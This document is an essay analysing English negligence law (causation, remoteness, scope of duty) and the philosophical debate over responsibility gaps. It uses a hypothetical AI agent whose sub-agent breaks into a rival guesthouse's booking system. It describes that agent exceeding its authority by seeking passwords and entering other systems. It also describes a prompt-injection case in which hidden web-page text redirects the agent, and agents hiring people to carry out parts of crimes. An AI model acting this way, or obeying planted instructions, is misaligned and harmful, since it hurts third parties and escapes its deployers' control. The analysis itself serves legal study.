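The draft compared autonomous acts to an "act of God", a natural event so extreme that it outweighs the defendant's carelessness as a cause of the harm. HSF Kramer report that a system's learning of new behaviour could in theory count as such an event and break the causal link between the developer and the output, but that the drafters expected judges to be slow to agree. The comparison seems strained, since nobody makes storms, whereas a company decides to train a model that will develop behaviour it cannot fully predict.

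"Highly likely" is stronger than the reasoning supports. The conclusion is best read as rejecting one defence, that the agent decided by itself. Even if the agent's decision doesn't break the chain, the rival must still show that Harbour or Norr owed it a duty and was careless. Freshfields report that, according to the same statement, developers of general-purpose models are in most circumstances less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of their models. The words "and/or" also leave open whether the rival should sue Norr or Harbour, the question that matters most to both companies.

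For misuse, the UKJT compares a developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will stab people but is not liable when they do. A&O Shearman doubt that the analogy is as strong as the UKJT suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. They also cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a company had created a source of danger by selling a ship for scrap when it knew the ship would probably go to a Bangladeshi yard with dangerous working practices. The analogy is also weaker for a company that runs an AI agent on its own servers, because the company can watch for misuse and stop it, while a knife manufacturer loses control of the knife when it sells it. The comparison therefore fits a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download better than it fits Harbour. But that developer cannot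 intervene later, which is a reason to expect more care before release.

### Whether somebody has to answer

The UKJT argues for holding companies liable for autonomous acts partly on policy grounds. Although an agent's act is close in substance to a human decision, if it broke the chain of causation, there might be nobody who could be held legally responsible. HSF Kramer say the draft relies on policy considerations that favour finding a legal person liable where harm has occurred.

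Taken alone, this argument would extend liability too far. A criminal who misuses an agent may be anonymous or beyond the reach of any court, as the draft accepts, and the victim then has nobody to sue either. Yet the draft says it is very unlikely that anyone further up the supply chain would be responsible for the misuse. English law also leaves many losses with the victim. Freshfields quote the UKJT's statement that, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The wish to find somebody liable also doesn't help a judge choose between the owner, Harbour and Norr.

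A narrower version of the argument is stronger. Courts stop tracing responsibility at a free human choice partly because the person who made it can be held responsible instead. An agent cannot be, so that reason does not apply, and a company should not be able to reduce its liability by making its product more autonomous. But a storm cannot be held responsible either, and an extreme one can still break the chain because the defendant's carelessness did not make it likely. It seems to follow that an agent's decision can break the chain only in the way an extraordinary event does, never in the way an adult's free choice does. This fits the UKJT's exception for unforeseeable kinds of act, but it leaves some victims without compensation.

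Mukherjee and Chang (2026) reach a similar position from American law in *Operational Agency*. They argue that an agent's harmful act can be the outcome that a person's conduct risked, rather than a new event that breaks the link between that person and the harm. In their running example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it starts several sub-agents that copy large amounts of protected material. If the company behind CreatorBot released it knowing that its sub-agents tended to copy whatever they could reach, the risk of copying made the release careless, just as the risk of the horses bolting made it careless to leave the van.

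Mukherjee and Chang would determine what risk somebody created by examining three features of the AI system. They would treat its pursuit of goals as evidence of human intent, its ability to predict results as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence of the care that people took. A diagram of the links among people, companies and AI systems would then help a court divide responsibility.

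The safety design is the most useful of these, because somebody chose it. Evidence about goals and predictions could mislead a court. Logs might show that the booking agent intended, in some sense, to empty the rival's rooms and predicted that this would work, but they would not show that the owner or anyone at Harbour intended or predicted it. Such evidence would also make the agent look more like a deliberate and informed actor, which would help a defendant argue that the chain had broken. Mukherjee and Chang's account of the existing law conflicts with their claim about created risks. They write that "AI severs the causal chain" when a sub-agent copies protected work, because American copyright law requires a deliberate human act for direct infringement. English negligence law has no such requirement, so their claim about created risks is easier to accept there than their claim that AI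 severs the chain.

### A stranger's web page

The case becomes harder if somebody else redirects the agent. Suppose the guesthouse agent would never have entered the rival's system by itself. A stranger with a grudge against the rival runs a web page about coastal walks. He has added text to the walking directions that human readers can't see, telling any AI agent that reads the page to enter the rival's booking system and cancel its reservations. The guesthouse agent opens the page while researching the brochure, treats the hidden text as an instruction, and starts the sub-agent.

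Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the pages it reads as a single text, and cannot always distinguish the parts it should follow. The result is both an autonomous act and misuse by a bad actor, so the UKJT's two conclusions lead to opposite answers.

The agent does not break the chain between the stranger and the rival. It is like the child in *Michael*, who gave the baby poison without knowing what it was. The stranger intended the cancellations and is responsible for them, although he never touched the rival's system and did not know whose agent would read his page.

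His act was also free, deliberate and informed, so on Hart and Honoré's principle it would normally protect everyone who came before him. The owner hardly needs that protection, because she had no reason to suspect a page about walks and was probably not careless. Norr may well need it, unless it took reasonable care to train the model to resist planted instructions. Even if it could have done more, it can still argue that it is like the knife manufacturer, because it supplied a general-purpose model and did not decide which websites or passwords the agent could use. On the UKJT's approach, the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances must be before its developer is liable for misuse.

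Harbour's position is different because it sold a product that routinely reads strangers' web pages and can also log in to other systems. Planted instructions are a well-known hazard of that combination and, in Lord Hoffmann's terms, are now a normal fact of life, like vandalism. Harbour could have made the agent ask for approval before it entered any new system, or withheld passwords from sub-agents whose instructions came from outside text. If reasonable deployers take such precautions and Harbour did not, it resembles the decorator who left the door unlocked, and the stranger's act does not break the chain between Harbour and the rival. The UKJT's exception for a company that had the power to prevent misuse leads to the same answer.

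Harbour would have a much better defence if the stranger had broken into its servers despite good security and rewritten the agent. That would be closer to *Littlewoods*, where the owner of an ordinary building had no warning of what intruders might do. An injection that used a method nobody had seen before would fall between these cases, and the outcome would depend on whether a court described the danger as planted instructions in general or as that particular method.

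Harbour also has its own reason to log what its agents read. If it recorded only what they wrote and did, the stranger's hidden text would be missing and the break-in would look like the agent's own idea, for which Harbour is "highly likely" to be liable. If the stranger is identified, he and Harbour would share the £60,000 loss, with most of it probably falling on him. If he is never found, a careless Harbour would have to pay all of it.

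## Remoteness and foreseeability

The rival guesthouse could still lose even if it proved that Harbour was careless, that the harm would not have happened without that carelessness, and that nothing broke the chain of causation. A careless person has to pay only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and lawyers call any other harm too remote. Harbour would be keen to argue that the harm was too remote, because people buy agents partly to find solutions that nobody had thought of.

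### The fire in Sydney Harbour

The rule comes from the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually known as *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* after the ship involved. In October 1951 the people refuelling the ship carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where a company was refitting another vessel with welding equipment. The works manager stopped the welding, made enquiries, concluded that it was safe, and let the work resume. Two days later, molten metal fell from the wharf and set light to cotton waste floating in the oil. The oil caught fire and badly damaged the wharf.

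Under *Re Polemis*, an English decision of 1921, the ship's charterers would have had to pay. Dock workers in that case had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The Court of Appeal held that a careless person is liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, rejected that rule as unjust. The trial judge had found that the charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, so they were not liable in negligence for the fire. Privy Council decisions do not strictly bind English courts, but English judges soon treated this one as the law.

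The oil had also done minor damage by congealing on the wharf owner's slipways. The judges did not think that liability for this damage could extend to the fire. They imagined a careless act that does the same unforeseeable damage to A and to C, and also some foreseeable damage to A. If the foreseeable damage made all the rest recoverable, A would be fully compensated and C would get nothing for the same unforeseeable loss. Each item of damage therefore has to pass the foreseeability test separately. Even if Harbour should have foreseen that its agent would double-book the owner's rooms, that would not make it liable for the break-in.

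### Burns, splashes and a rotten boat

Any harm can be classified in many ways, and the Privy Council gave no method for choosing among them. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went exploring. The younger knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was severely burned.

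The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The Post Office was liable anyway, because a child who played with a lamp might well burn himself, and the explosion was an unusual way for him to be burned. Lord Reid described the lamp as a known source of danger that had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and said that a defendant must pay even if the damage is much greater than anyone could have foreseen, so long as it is of the same kind. Harbour could not avoid liability by showing that it had foreseen a loss of only £5,000, not £60,000.

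Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Someone in a factory knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later, the heat broke down the cover, releasing steam that threw the liquid over the people nearby. Factories had used such covers for more than 20 years without anyone discovering that this could happen. Doughty, who had come to deliver a message, argued that everyone knew a falling object might splash people and that the eruption was only a larger splash. The judges held that the eruption was a different kind of accident, and he lost his £150 in damages.

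Doughty would probably have won if the judges had asked whether burns from the bath were foreseeable, and the boy in *Hughes* would have lost if they had asked whether an exploding lamp was foreseeable. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, distinguished them on the ground that the lamp was a known danger and the cover was not. That helps somewhat, but the molten cyanide in *Doughty* was a known danger too. A little over ten years after *The Wagon Mound*, the law lecturer Merrills observed that some later judgments seemed to have brought back refinements that the decision was supposed to have removed.

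In a third case, two courts chose different descriptions of the same accident. A council in south London left an abandoned boat beside a block of flats for at least two years. Two boys, aged 13 and 14, decided to repair it and sail it in Cornwall, and raised it with a car jack. After they had worked on it for about six weeks, the boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The council admitted that it should have removed the boat. But in the Court of Appeal's *Jolley, R (on the application of) v London Borough Of Sutton* (1998), Lord Woolf held that the council could have foreseen only that children might play on the boat and fall through the rotten planks. He called working underneath it "an activity very different from normal play".

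The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), describing the risk as that of children meddling with the boat and hurting themselves. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, Lords Hoffmann and Hobhouse reasoned that the council should have removed the boat anyway to prevent minor injuries, and that removing it would have prevented the serious one at no extra cost. Lord Steyn offered less guidance, saying that the answer needs "an intense focus on the circumstances of each case" (quoted in e-lawresources' *Jolley v Sutton*).

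### Three descriptions of the cancelled bookings

The widest description of what the rival suffered, "harm to third parties", is too wide to be the legal test. The charterers in *The Wagon Mound* could surely have foreseen some harm to other people's property from a large oil spill, and they still won. On this description, even the guesthouse owner would have no remoteness defence, because anyone who lets software act on the internet can foresee that it might harm a stranger somehow.

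On the narrowest description, the harm was "this intrusion by this route", down to the leaked password and the sub-agent's reading of "free up demand". No one at Norr or Harbour foresaw that sequence, and no reasonable person would have. *Hughes* rules out this description, because a claimant does not have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the exact chain of events. If judges required that, almost nobody would be liable for what an agent does, since every long run is unique in its details.

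That leaves something like "loss from unauthorised access to a computer", which is about as specific as "burns" in *Hughes* and corresponds to a danger that engineers recognise and know how to reduce. Lord Hoffmann's point about cost also supports this description. Harbour should probably have restricted its agent's logins anyway, if only to stop it changing the wrong customer's bookings, and the same restriction would have prevented the break-in at no extra cost. This seems the best available way to choose a description, because it depends on what the defendant should have done rather than on how a lawyer words the question. But a cheap precaution does not help the claimant if the harm was still different in kind from what the defendant should have foreseen.

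### Whether surprises are foreseeable

The rival might try to avoid choosing a description at all. Everyone who trains, sells or uses agents knows that they do things nobody predicted, so the rival could argue that surprises are foreseeable and no particular one is too remote. The cases about children give this argument some support. In *Hughes*, the Lords approved a lower judge's remark that the Post Office could not escape liability by saying it had not foreseen everything that a manhole and a lantern might suggest to a child. In *Jolley*, they relied on children's ingenuity for mischief.

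Lord Justice Diplock rejected a similar argument in *Doughty*. The trial judge had reasoned that everyone knew some substances would explode in such heat, so the factory should have taken every possible precaution against dropping in anything that could. Diplock objected that this would make the factory liable for an explosion "however meticulous the care" it took to check what went in. That would be strict liability, which he thought did not belong in negligence. The same objection applies if we replace "some substances explode" with "some of an agent's decisions do harm". If "something unexpected" counts as a kind of harm, limiting liability to foreseeable kinds of harm excludes nothing.

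In theory the rival would still have to prove that Harbour was careless, so liability would not become completely strict. But carelessness means failing to guard against a foreseeable risk, and the only reliable way to guard against an unspecified surprise is not to release the agent. Every company that released one would then be careless. The UKJT evidently does not go that far, because if it did, its exception for unforeseeable kinds of act would never apply.

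A more modest version of the argument is sound. The route an agent will take may be unpredictable even when the kinds of harm it can do are predictable, because those depend largely on what people have allowed it to do. Before it sold the first copy, Harbour could have predicted that an agent with a payment card might overspend, that one able to publish might defame someone, and that one able to log in to websites might log in where it shouldn't.

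Some results would still fall outside the list. Suppose the rival's booking software also cuts the electricity to any building without guests, so the cancellations turn off a freezer and spoil £3,000 of food. The rival would call this more loss from unauthorised access. Harbour would compare it to the cover in the cyanide bath, and would have a better chance than it has with the lost bookings. There was no reason to expect, from the agent's permissions or the way guesthouses ordinarily work, that cancelling bookings could turn off a freezer.

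### What each party could foresee

Judges ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have foreseen at the time of the carelessness. As the Privy Council put it, "After the event even a fool is wise." Experiments after Doughty's accident showed that such covers would always erupt. This finding came too late to help his claim, but it would have helped anyone later injured by the same mistake. The first victim of a new kind of failure can therefore go uncompensated even though defendants would be liable to the second.

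The first claim over the Sydney fire failed, but the owners of two ships damaged in it brought a separate claim and won in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966) because they had better evidence. It showed that a competent engineer on the ship that spilled the oil would have known the oil might catch fire, though this was unlikely. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk when there was no good reason to run it.

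Norr's knowledge would come mainly from testing. A developer that watches its model search for passwords in a simulated office can foresee unauthorised access, even if it never considered guesthouses. It can also learn from other companies' published incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. Testing less would help Norr little, because the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have found. The rival's lawyers should therefore ask early for Norr's test results, which the court can order Norr to disclose.

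Harbour knows less about the model but more about the business. It knows that guesthouses in one town compete for the same guests in August, that their booking systems are online, and that keeping a competitor's rooms empty could help an agent fill the rooms it was told to fill. It can read whatever Norr publishes about the model's behaviour, and it receives complaints from its customers. Of the three parties, it is best placed to foresee this kind of harm to this kind of victim.

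The owner saw an advertisement and a box to type in. She could foresee a silly price, a double booking or an embarrassing message, but probably not a break-in. Whittaker reports that the UKJT expects courts to hold a careless user liable for foreseeable harm, and the limit to foreseeable harm would usually protect someone in her position. It would not protect her if Harbour had warned her that the agent sometimes entered other people's systems, or if she had read in the activity log on the second day that the agent was trying the rival's passwords. A hotel chain with its own security staff could foresee more from the start.

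### Narrow applications and general-purpose models

The UKJT similarly distinguishes makers of narrow applications from makers of general-purpose models. Its example of a narrow application is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks the tool's developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to notice and would cause harm. Such a developer knows who will rely on the tool, for what purpose, and what happens if it is wrong. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a claimant may find it hard to show that its developer could have foreseen the one that caused the harm.

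This reasoning works well when the harm depends on the use. Norr could hardly have foreseen that someone would use its model to calculate doses for a rare animal disease, and a vet who did so without checking the answers would be a more natural defendant. The reasoning works less well when the model behaves badly in the same way whatever the task. A model that looks for other people's passwords when it gets stuck will do so for a guesthouse, a dentist or a football club. Norr then can't use the variety of uses as an excuse, because it needs to foresee only the behaviour. The UKJT's distinction depends on describing the harm by the customer's purpose, which is again a choice about the level of description.

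The conclusion about general-purpose models also covers "insufficiently tested" uses, where responsibility depends on who should have done the testing. If Harbour put the model to a new use without testing it, it makes sense to hold Harbour responsible first. If Norr skipped a test that any reasonable developer would have run, the lack of testing should count against Norr.

A&O Shearman describe the companies between the model's developer and the customer as the "squeezed middle". Harbour could promise its customers compensation when its own contract with Norr entitles it to none. The UKJT thinks that a company which has sent out updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to owe a duty of care. A&O Shearman find this surprising because it might discourage companies from fixing problems, though they think the danger of leaving a known problem alone would outweigh that disincentive. Sending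 out an update also makes a remoteness defence harder, since it is hard to call a harm unforeseeable after issuing a fix for it.

When somebody misuses a model, the UKJT allows that the developer may be liable on a different basis, for having created a "source of danger". Lord Goff made a similar exception for a man who kept fireworks in an unlocked shed. The UKJT thinks it "not impossible" that a developer would be liable on this basis if it made a model without suitable safeguards, knowing the model could do certain types of harm if misused. It expects such cases to be rare.

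The knowledge condition is stricter than ordinary foreseeability because Norr would have to know what its model could do, whereas ordinarily it is enough that it should have known. A&O Shearman add that English judges are reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited class of people, and that most established developers have safeguards that may show they took reasonable care. A claimant who overcomes these obstacles could then rely on *Hughes*, since a developer that released a known danger would find it hard to avoid liability just because the harm came about in an unexpected way.

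### What the duty was meant to protect against

Some foreseeable losses fall outside a defendant's responsibility because they have nothing to do with the reason for taking care. The House of Lords established this limit in *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), known as *SAAMCO*, which concerned careless property valuations. Suppose a valuer tells a bank that a building is worth £1 million when it is worth £700,000. The bank lends £900,000 relying on the valuation, the borrower defaults, the market falls, and the bank sells the building for £400,000. Leaving interest aside, the bank has lost £500,000.

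The bank would not have made the loan if the valuation had been right, so the valuer's mistake is a but-for cause of the whole loss. Falls in the market are also foreseeable. But the valuer owes only £300,000, the amount by which the valuation was wrong. The other £200,000 comes from the fall in the market, and the valuer's job was to report what the building was worth, not to protect the bank against falling prices.

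The UK Supreme Court returned to this principle in two appeals in 2021. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, an auditor had wrongly told a building society that it could use a particular accounting method for interest rate swaps, contracts that protect a lender against changes in rates. The society bought long-term swaps and later had to pay to get out of them. Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* explains that the court held that the scope of the duty depends on the purpose of the advice, judged objectively. The auditor's advice was about whether the society could use that accounting method, so the auditor was responsible for the cost of discovering that it could not. The auditor owed £13.4 million, according to the New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge accounting losses* (2021).

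Earlier judges had sorted such cases into "advice" and "information", but the majority dropped those labels (DLA Piper, 2021). The majority also set out six questions for all negligence claims. The first is whether the law of negligence recognises the harm at all (Brick Court Chambers, *Scope of duty revisited*, 2021). The rival's claim could fail on this question, before the court considers foreseeability. English courts usually refuse compensation for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or physical damage, unless the defendant had assumed some responsibility to the claimant. The rival's loss from cancelled bookings looks purely financial, and Harbour had never dealt with the rival.

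If the rival gets past that question, it must show that the precaution Harbour neglected was meant to prevent the kind of loss it suffered. Suppose Harbour promised a spending cap of £500, but a bug let the agent spend £800, and the agent used the extra £300 to rent the server from which the sub-agent entered the rival's system. Without the bug, the break-in would not have happened. But the cap was there to protect the owner's money, so Harbour should owe her £300 for the bug and owe the rival nothing for it. A block on unfamiliar logins, however, has protecting outsiders as one of its main purposes, so carelessly leaving it out could make Harbour responsible for the £60,000.

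This limit suits agents better than foreseeability does in one respect. It depends on what each safeguard was for, rather than how surprising the agent's behaviour was, and design documents written before the harm may settle a safeguard's purpose. The documents may also complicate the question. If Harbour's engineers had written that the cap would stop the agent from acquiring computers of its own, the rival would have a much better claim.

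### Nine hundred steps and four days

Under the cases, the break-in was not remote merely because it came 612 steps and several days after the owner's instruction. The fire in Sydney started two days after the spill, but the delay was not why the charterers won. Doughty lost although only a minute or two separated the falling cover from the eruption. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after an accident for which his employer was responsible, and killed himself six years later. The House of Lords held the employer liable for his death.

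Liability does not depend on the number of steps between the defendant's act and the damage. The Privy Council said that a defendant should not escape liability, however "indirect" the damage, if the events leading to it were foreseeable. In *Hughes*, the defendant was liable even though the boys had to enter the tent, fetch the ladder, climb down, come back up and trip over the lamp before the harm occurred.

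More steps can even make a harm easier to foresee. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering a system without permission, and that the steps are independent. Over a task of n steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

If each step has a 0.01% chance of going wrong, and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has about a 0.1% chance of at least one failure, which a deployer might reasonably ignore. For 900 steps, the chance is about 8.6%. Real steps are not independent, since one bad decision tends to lead to another, but the risk still rises with the number of steps. The longer a company lets its agent run, the more confident it should be that something will go wrong, even though it can predict less about any particular step.

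Over time, people can also learn of a risk and act on it. The owner's carelessness, if any, happened when she typed her instruction, so a court would judge her by what she could foresee then, unless she later saw a warning and ignored it. Harbour ran the agent for all four days and could have stopped it at any time, so a court could also ask what Harbour should have noticed on the third day. If Norr supplies the model as an online service, it too can respond to what it learns after release. If Norr published the model for anyone to download, a court would focus on what it could foresee at publication.

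The passage of time matters in itself only for the statutory deadline for suing. The rival generally has six years from the date of the damage to start a negligence claim.

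## Whether anyone is left to blame

A court could order Harbour to pay the rival £60,000 even if nobody there had behaved badly in the ordinary sense. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), for example, the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she was doing her best. Blame is more personal than legal liability, and some philosophers argue that there may be nobody who deserves it when a learning machine does harm.

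### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down a house, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The operating manual, printed or simply understood, marks the boundary. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and so has control over it.

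No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. He also imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The dog started galloping without the manufacturer programming it or the parents asking for it. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for actions they could not sufficiently control. Society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

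In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers even though it has registered that they are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will go astray, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the officer responsible on the same grounds if the weapon really chooses its own targets.

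Together the two papers give an argument with three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. When a learning machine acts by itself, no human being has enough control over that act or knows enough about it.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.

If all three are true, nobody deserves blame for what the machine did. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. That conclusion does not apply to guesthouses, since peacetime law tolerates many accidents for which nobody is to blame.

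The premise about the machine seems to hold for present systems. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages or destroying it, and argues that these would count as punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds a practical difficulty. If a court punished one session of an agent, the user could open another, and punishing the whole model would penalize copies that had done nothing.

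The premise about human control is weaker. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning after they are sold, whereas Norr's model did most of its learning before release. Norr could test the same model it released, though not in every situation an agent might meet. Matthias also conceded, in a footnote, that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the dangers. Many replies to his argument develop that concession.

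### Blame for launching the machine

People can often control whether a machine acts, even if they cannot control what it does next. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to bear full responsibility. He writes that the acts of such beings "can no longer be attributed to those who set them in motion". But the comparison also supports his opponents. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting and enlisting children under 15 and using them in fighting. Those acts were themselves crimes, so prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled any particular shot.

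Some philosophers have made this reply precise by defining control. On their definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The guesthouse owner did not control the break-in in this sense, because the same instruction would usually have led to something else. But without the instruction there would have been no risk of a break-in by her agent, so she controlled whether that risk existed. Matthias would not have accepted this, because he thought that a statistic about how often a machine goes wrong does not guarantee against its errors and so does not help to decide who is responsible.

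His answer is more convincing for the owner than for Harbour. Suppose one task in 10,000 ends in a break-in. The owner runs one task and can reasonably expect it to go well. If Harbour runs a million tasks a year, it should expect about 100 break-ins, and it can reduce that number by restricting logins. A company that knows this and does nothing seems to deserve blame for the break-ins, even if it could not have known who the victims would be.

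The reply does shift the blame from causing harm to taking an unreasonable risk. Two companies that take the same risk are equally to blame for taking it, even if only one of them does any harm. The rival may feel that this leaves no one to blame for its cancelled reservations. But drunk drivers raise the same puzzle, which philosophers call moral luck, so any remaining gap is not peculiar to machines. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs similarly asks those who worry about such gaps to explain exactly when they arise and why they would be so bad. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no gap because responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine.

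Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and finds too many responsible people rather than too few. He discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of him to shrug the death off as bad luck. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer, in which he acknowledges his part and explains what care he took. Anyone who causes a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against is answerable in this way, even if they did everything right. If software drives the lorry, its engineers, its testers and its user may all be answerable.

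On this view Norr, Harbour and perhaps the owner would each owe the rival an explanation, which would be worth having. But Matthias and Sparrow could accept this and still say that nobody deserves blame. Kiener sets blame aside and writes about answerability, so he closes the gap partly by changing the subject.

Other philosophers have split the gap into four, which explains some of the disagreement. A culpability gap means that nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap means that nobody can explain to the people affected why the harm happened, and a public accountability gap means that officials cannot explain it to citizens. An active responsibility gap means that the people who build and run the system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm. Better logs would help Harbour explain the break-in and clearer duties would help its engineers prevent another, but neither would make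 anyone culpable for the one that happened.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Harbour's chief executive could make such a promise, and it might oblige her to resign or the company to pay, but it could hardly make her guilty of anything she wasn't guilty of already. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, would rather leave some gaps open. If an ambulance service has one ambulance and two dying patients, it may be a mercy to spare dispatchers the burden of choosing. This argument doesn't fit a break-in at a competitor's guesthouse well, because nobody had to choose between two terrible options.

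### Many hands and the nearest human

So far Harbour has been treated as one person. Suppose instead that one engineer removed an approval step because customers found it annoying, another engineer enabled sub-agents, and a manager cut two weeks from the testing schedule. Each decision was defensible given what that person knew, but the break-in would not have happened without all three.

Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which borrowed the phrase from work on government. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive, in some cases fatal, overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards, cryptic error messages and overconfident testing all contributed. Nissenbaum listed three other obstacles to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming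 the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. AI agents add more hands because, as the encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes, technical systems spread a task over people and machines that affect one another.

Matthias's problem concerns what people can know about a learning machine. The problem of many hands has a different remedy, because it can hide responsibility even when the machine never learns. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what it does. Harbour could meet these conditions even if none of its staff did, because it could have had someone compare the three decisions. List has since compared AI systems with organisations, since both are non-human, goal-directed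 agents.

A group can be blamed as a whole only when the people involved belong to one organisation. Norr, Harbour and the guesthouse owner have no common procedure for making decisions, so there is no group to blame for what they did between them. Blame is also harder to divide among strangers than compensation, which a court can apportion.

With so many contributors, people may blame the most visible one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice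 flying by hand at that altitude misread what was happening. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error.

Elish studied a few well-known accidents, so her evidence shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The Uber crash in Arizona fits the pattern, since the safety driver alone bore criminal responsibility. An agent that works unattended for four days may have no operator at the controls. The nearest human might be whoever clicked "yes" on a vague request for approval, or someone the agent had hired.

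### Crimes without a guilty mind

Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can already hire people. One advertisement in February 2026 asked somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into errands and give each to a different person. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people who register a company and organise meetings, and the user is shocked to find out.

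English criminal law treats a helper who does not know what he is doing as an "innocent agent" and the person who used him as the perpetrator. The mother in the 1840 poisoning case was guilty of murder on this basis. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends that philosophers look at such doctrines, since lawyers have long dealt with people who direct the wrongdoing of others.

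Under the doctrine, guilt is traced back to a person behind the act who had a guilty mind, such as the stranger who planted the hidden instructions. If the agent came up with the break-in by itself, the only person behind it is an owner who wanted her rooms filled, and no one is guilty because she had no guilty mind.

Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic offence of unauthorised access requires that the accused intended to gain access to a computer and knew at the time that the access was unauthorised. The guesthouse owner did not know that anyone was entering the rival's system. Harbour's engineers may have known that their agent sometimes did such things, but that is different from knowing about this break-in. To convict Harbour itself, a prosecutor would also usually have to prove that somebody senior had the required intent and knowledge. Unless more evidence emerged, probably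 nobody would be guilty of the offence.

Suppose the sub-agent needed a code displayed behind the rival's reception desk, and paid a student £40 to photograph it. If it told him that the rival had ordered a security test and he believed this, he would be an innocent agent. If he suspected the truth and chose not to ask, a court might treat his deliberate ignorance as knowledge. He would then be the only person with a guilty mind, even though he understood the least of the plan. Krook notes that when the user is anonymous, the hired human may be the only person the police can identify, which would give them a strong incentive to find a way to charge him. If they did, the student would take the blame for everyone else.

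Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired human would each be liable in five scenarios. Of the 20 resulting outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, where a user deliberately orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew or intended, or whether they were negligent, and in nine there is none. These figures make the gap in liability look larger than it is. Five of the nine concern the AI agent, which no court could convict in any scenario. Someone is also left to blame if just one party is liable, and Krook thinks the hired humans would be liable in all five scenarios if they knew enough.

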